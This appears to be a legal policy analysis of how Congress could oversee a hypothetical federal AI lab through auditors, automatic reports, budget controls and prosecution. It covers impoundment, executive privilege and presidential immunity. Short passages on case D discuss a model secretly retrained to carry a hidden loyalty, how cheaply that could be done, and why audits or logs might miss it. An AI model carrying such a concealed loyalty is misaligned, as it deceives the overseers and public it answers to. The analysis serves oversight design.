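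A private auditor named in the statute would be harder to dismiss, since only Congress could replace it. But the lab would probably pay it, and the executive branch could deny the auditor's staff security clearances. Since 2002, independent directors rather than managers have had to choose a listed American company's auditor. Similarly, GAO could hire and pay private specialists to examine the lab, which would also get around federal salary limits.

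### Finding out and blocking

An auditor who serves Congress is on firm constitutional ground only when gathering information. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court considered an election commission on which congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members. It held that the commission could gather information, as a congressional committee might, but could not make binding rules or sue people who broke the law.

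The Supreme Court repeated this contrast in *Slaughter*. Its examples of bodies that Congress had chartered without giving them executive power included the Boy Scouts and a society of florists. The FTC investigates too, but it also enforces the law against the firms it investigates.

It would be safer for an auditor to report a finding and for a judge or Congress to act on it than for Congress to make the consequences automatic, for instance by requiring a model to be shut down as soon as the auditor reported a hidden loyalty. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court refused to let the comptroller general decide spending cuts, so an auditor who could halt the lab would probably have to be an executive official whom the president could fire.

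The president's lawyers would still argue that inspecting individual requests is law enforcement, not help with legislation. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not investigate merely to enforce the law, and that its demands for a president's personal papers need a real legislative purpose. The statute should therefore tie the audits to questions Congress has to answer anyway, such as whether the ban on election messages works and how much computing the lab needs.

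### The objections about secrecy

The executive's strongest objection is that a complete log of what intelligence analysts ask the lab's models would be among the most valuable things a foreign spy could steal, and every new reader adds a risk. The log would also contain the profiles that the law is supposed to prevent. These are good reasons to keep the entries at the lab, send only the codes outside, and require auditors with clearances to read a sample of the entries on site. Auditors could wait to read logs of a military operation until it was over.

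They are poor reasons to exempt security work altogether. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or war in countries from the United States to China. It found that centralised systems under executive direction, particularly in security and military institutions, often face no formal oversight. A federal AI lab would fit that description, and a national security exemption would cover most of its work.

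The legal objection is harder to answer, because presidents have constitutional control of classified information and also claim a privilege for their communications with advisers. Congress has long seen classified material under negotiated arrangements, so a court might accept audits by people with clearances. It would be more protective of messages from the president or senior White House aides, which in cases A to C could be the most important entries in the log. An auditor barred from those entries might find a profile of a senator and learn when it was made and which databases it used, but not who asked for it.

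## Would mandatory reports to Congress expose misuse?

An auditor who could not read the White House's entries in the lab's log would have to ask Congress for help. Congress could instead require the lab to report sensitive uses to it directly. Federal law already requires presidents to report several kinds of action, and they comply with some of these requirements much better than others.

### Reports the law already requires

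The strictest reporting rules apply to covert action. Under the U.S. Code, the president must approve each operation in a written finding and send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that this requirement covers cyber capabilities used in covert action, so some of a federal AI lab's work would already need a finding.

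In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. A president who tells nobody beforehand must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define.

The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the eight-member rule to 1980. President Carter had not told the committees about an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran until after it failed. Senator Birch Bayh suggested that presidents who feared leaks could tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody" in Congress would know. The eight members cannot veto an operation, and critics complain that the members cannot take notes or consult their staff.

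Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few members of Congress who knew about President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance programme. In July 2003 he sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter, and kept a sealed copy, saying that without staff or lawyers to consult he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". President Obama's intelligence director later told the Senate that the programme had never been a covert action, according to Secrecy News, so the procedure for briefing only eight members should not have applied to it.

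Outsiders can't tell how often presidents skip covert-action notices. The Congressional Research Service found in 2013 that the record of compliance was unclear.

Reports on the use of force are easier to check. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have sent well over a hundred reports, but only one, in 1975, cited the provision that starts the 60-day period, and that operation had already ended. Presidents also interpret "hostilities" narrowly. The Obama administration argued that bombing Libya in 2011 did not amount to hostilities, and the Trump administration said the same in 2025 about strikes on suspected drug boats.

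Before the strikes on Iran in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reached seven of the eight leaders by phone. The Armed Services Committees heard only after the attack had begun, according to KIOS's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026). Prompt notice did not give Congress control of the war. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reported that another attempt in Congress to stop it failed nearly seven months later.

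Presidents have openly ignored some duties to give notice in advance. In January 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. In 2020 he did give that notice before removing Inspector General Michael Atkinson, but put him on leave at once, so Atkinson could not use the time. In 2014 President Obama moved five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier, without the 30 days' notice the law required. The GAO found this was illegal, but nobody faced a penalty.

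### Iran-Contra

In the Iran-Contra affair, President Reagan himself decided that Congress should not receive a report. In 1985 he approved Israel's shipments of American missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. The CIA helped with one shipment without a finding. Its deputy director then insisted on a finding, and in December Reagan signed one that retroactively approved the operation. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later tore it up.

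On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, which authorised direct American sales. In it he ordered the CIA's director, William Casey, not to report it to Congress "until I otherwise direct". Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey signed an agreement promising to tell the Senate Intelligence Committee before any continuing operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time.

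Reagan never lifted his order. The secretaries of state and defence had both argued against the sales, but neither told Congress. The affair came out on 3 November 1986, almost ten months after the finding, when a Lebanese magazine reported that Reagan's former national security adviser had visited Tehran. Later that month, Justice Department lawyers searched the office of Oliver North, the White House aide who ran the operation, and found a memo about diverting the profits to the Nicaraguan rebels. North had shredded many papers, and he and Poindexter had deleted thousands of emails. Investigators recovered the emails from White House backup tapes.

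In December 1986 the Justice Department advised that the phrase "timely fashion" in the law on reporting covert actions left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress. Congress rewrote the law in 1991 but kept that phrase. The new law banned approval after the fact and required each finding, the president's written approval of a covert action, to name every agency involved and state whether outsiders would take part. It also provided that no finding could authorise a breach of the law. President George H. W. Bush had promised that when he did not tell Congress in advance, he would do so within a few days, but he claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

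A president who wanted to hide misuse of the lab could withhold a report in the same way. The backup tapes suggest that automatic records would work better, because the computer system made the tapes without anyone deciding to inform Congress.

### How presidents resist

Presidents often object to a reporting duty when they sign it into law. In March 2020 Congress created an inspector general for pandemic spending and required him to tell Congress if an agency refused him information. President Trump wrote in his signing statement that he would not treat this requirement as permission to report without presidential supervision.

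Executive privilege is the claim that presidents may keep some communications confidential. The Supreme Court recognised it in the 1974 case over Nixon's tapes, but held that Nixon could not use it to withhold evidence needed for a criminal trial. The Court did not decide when a president can use it to refuse a demand from Congress, so these disputes usually end in negotiation or delay.

Delay in enforcing congressional subpoenas often favours the president. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, about President Trump's attempts to limit the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The White House told him not to testify. An appeals court held that the House had standing, but a panel of that court then held that no statute gave it the right to sue. McGahn testified in private in June 2021, after Trump had left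 office. Other House committees subpoenaed Trump's financial records in April 2019. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) the Supreme Court sent that dispute back to the lower courts with a stricter test for congressional subpoenas of a president's papers, and the parties did not settle until September 2022.

The executive can also miss a deadline or stop publishing. In November 2025 Congress voted almost unanimously to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein within 30 days. The department released only some of them by the deadline and millions more pages weeks later. Democrats maintain that officials wrongly redacted or withheld many records, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026). The department's leadership denies shielding the president. In March 2025 the White House budget office took down the website where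 the law required it to post its spending instructions to agencies. Watchdog groups sued, and the site returned in August after they won in court. They could sue because the office had withheld information that the law required it to publish.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and the administration has prepared for their investigations. On 16 November 2026 the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before any employee agreed to testify. Four days later the president signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors to tell the White House about any request from Congress concerning their government work. Contractors must also withhold whatever the White House or the agency considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests*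 (2026).

The White House defends its order on contractors' answers to Congress by saying that uncoordinated answers could expose privileged information and discourage agencies from sharing secrets with contractors. The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026) quotes Jamie Raskin, who will chair the House Judiciary Committee, as saying the order had "all the force of an inter-office memo". Law firms quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* agree that the order does not override a subpoena. But it sets no deadline for the White House's review, and one firm asks whether it also covers requests from the Government Accountability Office. If a contractor ran the federal AI lab, its managers would have to choose between defying Congress and risking the contract.

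Congress can respond in several ways, but all of them require a majority that wants to act, and most are slow or depend on someone else. It can hold an official in contempt, but the prosecutor who would bring a criminal case works for the president. Either chamber can arrest a person who defies it, though neither has done so since 1935. The Senate can hold up nominations. Congress can also impeach, and in 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved a third article against Nixon for defying its subpoenas.

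### Which party controls Congress

James Madison expected members of Congress to defend their institution against the president. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties overturned this expectation almost at once. Members of the president's party tend to win or lose elections with him, so they have little reason to embarrass him. On this view, Congress checks the president mainly when the other party controls at least one chamber.

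The evidence mostly suggests that Congress investigates the executive branch more under divided government, when different parties control the two branches, though political scientists have disagreed. David Mayhew, in *Divided We Govern* (1991), counted high-publicity investigations of the executive branch from 1946 to 1990 and found about as many under unified government as under divided government. David Parker and Matthew Dull examined 1947 to 2004 in "Divided We Quarrel" (2009) and found more investigations, and more intensive ones, under divided government, although the effect varied with the period and the party.

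The period studied includes years when both parties had liberal and conservative wings. The difference between how Congress investigates presidents of its own party and those of the other party seems larger now. In 2005 the *Boston Globe* reported that a Republican House committee had taken 140 hours of sworn testimony on whether President Clinton had used the White House Christmas card list to find donors. Under a Republican president, a House committee had taken 12 hours on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. *The Irish Times* describes Republican leaders as generally unwilling to challenge President Trump in the two years before the 2026 election.

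If the law sent reports on the lab only to committee chairs, the reports would be least useful when the president's party controlled Congress, because the minority party would have the strongest motive to read them but would not receive them.

### What a minority member could do with a report

A member without a majority cannot issue a subpoena or call a hearing. Since 2017 the Justice Department has maintained that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, have no authority to conduct oversight. The White House counsel repeated this argument to Democrats in November 2026.

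A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House's main oversight committee request information from agencies. In 2017, Democrats on the committee used it to seek records about a government building in Washington that Trump's company leased for a hotel. The agency refused, and the members sued. An appeals court held in 2020 that they had standing to sue. After the Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, the members dropped the case in 2023, and the Court threw out the ruling.

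But a member who already has secret information can reveal it in Congress without being prosecuted or sued, because the Constitution protects what members say there. This protection allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. Few members risk this, since their own chamber can punish them. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he would not say what the interpretation was. The public learned it two years later, when the Verizon order leaked.

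Members of Congress can sometimes contradict a president without revealing secrets. After briefings on the Iran strikes, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said he had seen "zero evidence" of an imminent threat to the United States. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said he could not discuss a classified briefing, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Who Have Been Briefed On Iran Say They’ve Still Not Seen* (2026).

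### A reporting rule for the lab

These problems suggest a rule under which the lab's machines would report to Congress without waiting for an official to decide.

1. **Automatic entries.** The machines would send an entry within a day of each sensitive use: analysing a named person in the United States, writing messages for many recipients, drafting legal papers, or changing a model's weights. Each entry would give the time, the requesting office, the databases opened and the legal basis claimed. The profile or document itself would stay at the lab.
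2. **A custodian in the legislative branch.** A small office would store the entries on its own computers. The party leaders of both chambers would choose its head jointly, and only a joint decision could remove that person.
3. **Access for both parties.** The chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee could read the entries and send cleared staff, without each other's consent.
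4. **An alarm for silence.** If entries stopped arriving for a day, the custodian would have to tell every member of Congress and the public.
5. **Delayed publication.** The custodian would publish totals every three months and the entries after three years, with private people's names removed. Only the leaders of both parties together could keep an entry secret for longer.

The number of records to check looks manageable. FBI staff ran 7,413 searches on Americans in 2025, and one person checking 100 a day could get through them in about 74 working days. A lab used by many agencies would produce far more records, but a few dozen readers could probably keep up with the checking.

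Congress cannot easily notice a report that never arrives. Reagan exploited that weakness, and the alarm addresses it. A president could still order the lab to stop sending entries, but would have to do so openly. Either house could then sue, if Congress had given it that right.

The custodian would only gather information, as an auditor who serves Congress does, so the office should survive a constitutional challenge. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court distinguished the vetoes it struck down from laws that require the executive to report to Congress and wait before acting. Entries on the White House's own requests would be harder to defend. In 1977 the Court upheld a law that took Nixon's tapes and papers out of his control, partly because archivists in the executive branch would screen them, but this custodian would work for Congress. Congress could reduce the risk by leaving the wording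 of White House requests out of the entries and sending only the time, the type of task and the databases used.

### The four cases

The rule helps most in case A. A Democratic senator could see that an agency had analysed her colleagues or a group of reporters, and ask what investigation justified it. She might be unable to name the targets in public, but she could demand an inspector general's review. The officials involved would also know that their opponents could read the entry. But an entry that falsely described an investigation would still look proper.

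In case B, secrecy has little justification because the government would be sending the messages to the public anyway. The lab's AI systems could publish a sample of each campaign's messages, and the rule for choosing recipients, on the day they wrote the messages. Rival candidates would then have evidence that targeting would otherwise hide from them, and could go to court before most voters had received anything.

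In case C, the rule could require a government case number for every legal document. The president's private lawsuit would then stand out because it would have no such number, though staff could enter a false one. Entries about a business deal would probably not attract attention unless they named the family company.

In case D, the custodian would receive an entry recording that the lab had changed a model, with no information about the hidden loyalty. If a tester later found odd behaviour, the entry would help show when the lab had made the change and who had approved it.

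### The security objections

The executive would object that Congress leaks, and spies might also steal the entries. To limit the damage, the machines could replace names with codes, except those of members of Congress, candidates, large donors and accredited journalists. They would also withhold an entry from any member of Congress it named. This would protect investigations, but an activist in none of those groups would get less protection from misuse. As with audits, entries about a military operation could wait until it was over.

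Members of Congress could also misuse the entries by publishing one that made a lawful inquiry look sinister. In 2018 Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee voted to release a classified memo on the surveillance of Carter Page but not the Democrats' reply, which appeared three weeks later. Requiring the custodian to release related entries together would make selective disclosure harder, though members could still speak publicly about individual entries.

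The executive's own systems are not always safer. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background records of more than 20 million people from its personnel agency. The custodian would also need protection from the executive. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computers the CIA had supplied to Senate staff investigating its treatment of detainees.

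## Can Congress control the lab through its budget?

If members of Congress objected to what they read in reports on the lab's work, they could use their control over its funding to respond. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", so a federal AI lab could not lawfully buy chips or pay engineers unless Congress had voted the funds.

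Congress could limit the lab's spending to try to stop the president from paying for misuse. It could also set minimum amounts that he must spend on the lab's safety and audit teams, to try to keep him from withholding their money until they did as he wished. Since 2025, courts have struggled to enforce such minimums.

### How spending limits work

An appropriation sets an amount, a purpose and usually an end date. Under a rule dating from 1809, an agency may spend the money only for the purpose Congress set. If Congress gave the lab $300 million for safety testing, the director could not use it to draft the president's court filings.

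The budget limits the director more when Congress divides the money more finely. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service closed a programme for disabled Native American children. It had described the programme to congressional committees for years but paid for it out of a lump sum. The Supreme Court held unanimously that judges could not review the closure, because no statute set money aside for the programme. To control what the lab does, Congress would therefore need to write a separate amount, or line item, for each activity into the law itself.

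Congress can also forbid a particular use of the lab with a clause that begins "None of the funds". Existing examples include the annual ban on propaganda and a clause that since 2014 has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the marijuana clause allowed defendants who had fully complied with state law to ask a judge to halt their prosecutions. The ruling is encouraging because it concerned prosecution, where presidents claim the most independence, though it predates the Supreme Court's 2024 immunity decision. Most such clauses last only a year, so a ban on misusing the lab belongs in its founding statute.

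The Antideficiency Act backs up these rules. It forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to spend money before Congress appropriates it. Paying for something Congress has banned also breaks the act, because the amount available for it is zero. An official who does this knowingly and wilfully can go to prison for up to two years, but nobody appears ever to have been convicted.

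The executive can get around a spending limit in several ways. In 2019 President Trump wanted more money for a border wall than Congress had approved, so the Pentagon moved $2.5 billion from other accounts under a law that allows some transfers. The Supreme Court let the work proceed because the challengers probably had no right to sue under that law. In October 2025 the Pentagon used about $8 billion meant for research to pay soldiers during a government shutdown, and few people had an injury that would let them sue. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, argues that appropriations law accepts very broad grants of discretion to the executive and often escapes judicial review.

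### What misuse would cost

Even a perfectly enforced limit would not stop misuse that costs very little. Suppose the lab's model writes a million tokens (word fragments) about each of 10,000 people, roughly the number of targets that the IRS's Special Service Staff had under Nixon. Even work that thorough would take only 10 billion tokens, which cost $200,000 at $20 per million. That price is an assumption, a little below the $25 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

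The table compares this with other misuses at a lab with 50,000 AI chips and a budget of $2 billion a year, assuming an hour on one chip costs $3.

| Misuse | Assumed work | Cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: files on 10,000 people | 10 billion tokens | $200,000 | 0.01% |
| B: a message to each of 50 million voters | 25 billion tokens | $500,000 | 0.025% |
| C: drafts for a private lawsuit | 5 million tokens | $100 | Almost nothing |
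| D: retraining an existing model to be loyal | 1,000 chips for a week | About $500,000 | 0.025% |
| D: training a new loyal model from scratch | 25,000 chips for 90 days | $162 million | 8% |

No workable spending cap could stop cases A to C, because the lab's lawful work needs a budget thousands of times larger than those cases would cost. Prices would have to rise a hundredfold before the 10,000 files took 1% of the budget. In case B, delivering the messages may cost more than writing them. Mailing 50 million letters at 50 cents each would cost $25 million, an expense an auditor could find, but emails would cost far less.

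A secret model trained from scratch is the exception, because it would take a twelfth of the lab's money. If Congress had given a fixed sum for each approved model, the director would have to take the money from something else. The president's helpers would probably avoid this by retraining a model the lab already had.

### Metering computing time like money

Congress could also appropriate computing time directly. The Department of Energy already allots time on its largest supercomputers in a similar way. Researchers apply for a number of hours, and the software charges each job to a project's account.

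With 50,000 chips, the lab would have 438 million chip-hours a year. Congress might assign 200 million to training, 170 million to work for agencies and 40 million to safety tests, and keep the rest in reserve. The scheduling software would reject any job that had no account or whose account had run out. To leave room for emergencies, the director could move up to 10% between accounts after telling Congress.

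Metering chip-hours makes a secret training run easier to detect than a cash limit does. A lab that owns its chips has already paid for them, so the run might add little to its bills beyond electricity. But it would use 54 million chip-hours, an eighth of the year's supply, and agencies waiting for the chips would notice.

As with an auditor's count of computing time, small jobs would still pass unnoticed. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, the 10,000 files would take about 2,800 chip-hours, or a little over three minutes of the lab's capacity. Retraining a model would take less than 0.04% of the year's supply, and staff could record it under a legitimate-sounding account. Congress would also have to count calculations rather than hours, since newer chips do more in an hour, and it would need an outside body to verify the count.

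### Can the president refuse to spend?

A president who wanted the lab's safety testers to approve a model could pressure them by withholding their funding. Withholding or delaying money that Congress has appropriated is called impoundment, and a president can also use it for personal ends. In 2020, the GAO found that the White House had broken the law by withholding military aid to Ukraine.

Nixon impounded funds on a large scale. In 1972 Congress overrode his veto of a law that provided up to $11 billion over two years to help cities build sewage works. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to allot no more than $5 billion. New York City sued, and in *Train v. City of New York* (1975) the Supreme Court held that the law required the agency to allot the full sums. The justices relied on the wording of the statute, so they did not decide whether the Constitution ever lets a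 president impound funds.

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel money must send Congress a special message asking it to rescind the amount. He may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, then must release it unless both houses have agreed to the request. He may delay spending for routine reasons but not because he dislikes the policy. The GAO's comptroller general can sue if the executive still withholds the money. The GAO seems to have sued only once, in 1975, and it dropped the case when the government released the funds.

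Supporters of impoundment reply that presidents have left money unspent since Thomas Jefferson, and that nobody gains when an agency spends money it doesn't need. A safety test, for example, can become obsolete before the lab runs it. But the act already lets the president ask Congress to cancel money that is no longer needed, and in 2025 Congress canceled about $9 billion at the president's request.

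### The pocket rescission

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump froze foreign aid, and groups that depended on the money sued. In *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the groups could not sue to enforce the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, and could not present a dispute about a statute as a constitutional claim.

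In late August 2025, the president asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, about a month before much of it expired. The president can withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, so much of the aid would expire even if Congress did nothing. Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission, and no president had tried it for nearly 50 years. A district judge ordered the government to commit the funds. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for the $4 billion still in dispute, and the money lapsed.

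The Supreme Court majority gave two main reasons in its brief order in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The 1974 act probably prevents private groups from using the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce spending laws, and the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. The Court called this a preliminary view and did not say that pocket rescissions are lawful.

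Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, quoted the 1974 act's disclaimer that nothing in it affects the claims "of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". She pointed out that states, groups and individuals had brought more than 60 lawsuits against Nixon's impoundments, and that his budget director credited the litigation with helping to end them. She reasoned that it would be odd for Congress to abolish the kind of lawsuit that had just worked. Her reading of the text is more natural, but a lab's testers could not rely on it.

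The president attempted another pocket rescission on 25 September 2026, this time of about $810 million in mostly domestic spending. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) notes that the House had already left until November. Cato thought the spending wasteful but blamed Congress for never closing the gap in the Impoundment Control Act, which does not say what happens when fewer than 45 days remain before the money expires. Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the president may not withhold money past its expiry date, "regardless of size".

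The GAO could not have sued in time to save the money. The act requires it to file a statement with Congress and then wait 25 days before suing. Even if it had filed on the day of the message, it would have had to wait until 20 October, and the money expired on 30 September. The GAO's own funding and its power to sue are also vulnerable. According to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025), a Republican bill would have cut its funding by about $500 million and barred it from suing under the act.

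Private plaintiffs have done somewhat better this time. Seven states and a group of education grantees sued, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). Housing advice groups, which are losing nearly all of a $57.5 million programme, also sued. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the government is punishing the groups for their past speech. Hood-Nuño's *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (2026) reports that Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline on the last night so that the money would not lapse.

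Judge Cobb heard arguments in late November and has not yet ruled. The delays have already led some of the housing agencies to cut staff and opening hours, according to Public Radio East's *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute* (2026). Similar delays would hurt an AI lab's safety team, whose engineers could find other work within weeks.

Two cases over canceled grants help show which claims succeed. In August 2026 six of ten judges on the full appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had probably broken the law by ending climate grants over a policy disagreement (Los Angeles Times, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong to terminate climate*, 2026). In November the administration asked the Supreme Court to let it cancel the $16 billion in grants (ABC News, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*,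 2026). The same month the Court left in place an order protecting researchers whose grants the government had ended because of their viewpoints. In the western states that order came from, grantees with free-speech claims can go to an ordinary federal court (Legal 500, *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review*, 2026). Those with only a contract claim must use a special court, which can award money but can't restore a grant.

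### Making the safety money harder to withhold

All these plaintiffs were outside the government and expected to receive the money. A safety team inside the lab would have no such claim to its own budget. Congress could therefore pay part of the money to outside testers, such as universities, and give them an express right to sue for it. That would remove the obstacle that defeated the foreign aid groups.

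Congress could also remove the expiry date from the lab's funds, as it often does by making money available "until expended". A pocket rescission works only because the money expires. Without an expiry date, the president would have to release the money after 45 days of session, though he could send another rescission request or delay. Representative Brendan Boyle has proposed requiring the White House budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires (Boston 25 News, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). Republican leaders have so far refused to ban rescission requests late in the year, although Susan Collins, the Senate's top Republican on spending, called the 2026 cancellation "a clear violation of the law" (The UnPopulist, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*).

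A stronger device would tie the safety money to something the president wants. Congress did this in December 2025, when it held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until he handed over videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. For the lab, the clause might read:

> None of the funds made available to the laboratory may be used to operate or train its models in any quarter until the safety and audit offices have received their full funding and computing time for that quarter.

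Under this clause, a president who withheld money from the testers would lose the models too, and staff who kept the models running would personally risk violating the Antideficiency Act. But the clause might also shut down systems the army relied on. Congress could exempt military operations already under way, but a president would try to interpret that exemption broadly.

Auditors who work for Congress are easier to protect. The White House budget office releases most agencies' money in instalments, which gives it a chance to withhold some, but by law it can't do this with the legislative branch's funds. Only Congress could cut off funding for the Government Accountability Office, or for a congressional office that received the lab's automatic reports.

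When Congress misses its funding deadline, the Antideficiency Act lets agencies continue only work that protects life or property, but the executive decides what qualifies. The White House could declare the lab's models essential to national security and keep them running while furloughing the auditors. The founding statute should require the lab to stop running its models during any funding lapse that halts its audits.

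### Money outside the annual budget

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) doesn't depend on annual votes in Congress for its funding. Its designers wanted to keep financial firms from attacking it through Congress, so since 2010 the law has required the Federal Reserve to transfer whatever amount the bureau's director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. Payday lenders argued that this was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it. Congress could therefore give the lab's safety office permanent funding.

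Such an income does not protect an agency from the president's appointees or from Congress, as the bureau's later troubles show. In February 2025 the president's budget director, Russell Vought, became acting head of the bureau and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter. Congress almost halved the cap on the bureau's funding that summer. In November the Justice Department concluded that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, of which there were none. Three district judges rejected that theory, most recently Ann Aiken on 25 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. She held that the director has a duty to ask for the money and that refusing to ask violated the separation of powers. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero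 Out Funds* (2026) describes this as the first constitutional ruling in the dispute.

Russell Vought, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requested money for the bureau under protest after court orders. The bureau's funding was vulnerable because it depended on a request from a director the president can fire. For the lab's safety office, the law should set the amount and the payment date and require the Treasury to pay automatically.

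Funding the whole lab outside annual appropriations would be a mistake. If Congress let the lab sell its services and keep the proceeds, which would normally go to the Treasury, commercial customers might soon pay for everything. Congress could still pass a law to restrict that money, but the president could veto it. With annual funding, he needs a new law each year to keep the lab open. After *Slaughter*, the Cato Institute urged Congress to move the CFPB onto annual appropriations, partly because the ruling gives the president control over agencies' broad discretion. The argument is stronger for an AI lab. Funding for its models should depend on annual votes, and only its safety and audit offices should have a guaranteed income.

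A president can also get around limits on the lab's budget by having another agency pay. The law generally lets one agency buy services from another, so the FBI could pay for the files in case A out of its own funds. To prevent this, a ban has to cover use of the lab's systems regardless of which agency pays.

An administration can also use private or foreign money to get around a spending ban. In 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from spending anything to support the Nicaraguan rebels. Reagan's aides argued that the ban did not cover White House staff, and they raised money from private donors and about $32 million from Saudi Arabia. During the 2025 shutdown, a private donor gave the Pentagon $130 million towards soldiers' pay. A technology company that wanted the president's favour could similarly offer the lab free computing time, so the statute should forbid the lab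 from accepting gifts of money or computing.

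## Could a president or an aide be prosecuted?

If a president misused the lab despite the budget rules, prosecutors could later try to punish the people responsible. In 2023 a federal grand jury charged Donald Trump, then out of office, with four crimes over his attempts to overturn the 2020 election. These were the first charges against a former president for conduct in office. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court gave former presidents broad protection from such charges. The ruling does not give aides or lab staff the same protection.

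### What the Court decided

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a six-to-three majority, divided a president's acts by how closely they are tied to the office:

- **Core powers.** A former president has absolute immunity for using powers that the Constitution gives the president alone, such as pardoning people, dismissing executive officials and recognising foreign governments. No criminal law can reach these acts, even a law that names the president.
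- **Other official acts.** Immunity here is at least presumptive. A prosecutor must show that applying the criminal law would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority and functions. The Court left open whether this immunity is in fact absolute.
- **Unofficial acts.** A former president has no immunity for these.

An act counts as official unless it is "manifestly or palpably" beyond the president's authority. Judges may not ask why the president acted or call an act unofficial merely because it broke a law that applies to everyone.

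Trump had allegedly pressed the Justice Department to open sham investigations into election fraud and threatened to replace the acting attorney general, who resisted. Roberts held that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution for this, because the executive alone decides what to investigate, even when its purpose is improper.

The majority also held that, even at a trial for a private crime, prosecutors may not use testimony or private records from the president's advisers to examine an official act for which he is immune. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the rest of the opinion, rejected this part. She argued that jurors in a bribery case have to hear what the president gave in return for the money.

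Any prosecution would also have to wait, because the Justice Department has long maintained that the Constitution forbids prosecuting a sitting president.

### Later rulings

No court has applied the decision in a federal criminal trial. Special counsel Jack Smith rewrote the election indictment to remove the Justice Department allegations, then dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election.

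Civil lawsuits have gone further, because a president's immunity from damages also does not cover acts outside official duties. On 31 March 2026, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in lawsuits over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He found most of the disputed conduct unofficial, including Trump's speech to the crowd that morning, according to Selendy Gay (2026), a law firm for eight of the police officers who sued. Mehta had allowed the claims to proceed in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026).

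The evidence rule matters most in New York, where a state jury convicted Trump in May 2024 of falsifying business records to hide a $130,000 payment to an adult film performer. Trump's lawyers say jurors should not have seen tweets he sent as president or heard testimony from Hope Hicks, a White House aide. Schonfeld reports in *Appeals court questions if Trump's conviction survives presidential immunity* that one appeals judge asked at a hearing on 5 November 2026 whether the tweets were official messages. Prosecutors told the jury that Hicks's account was devastating, but now argue that the verdict could stand without it.

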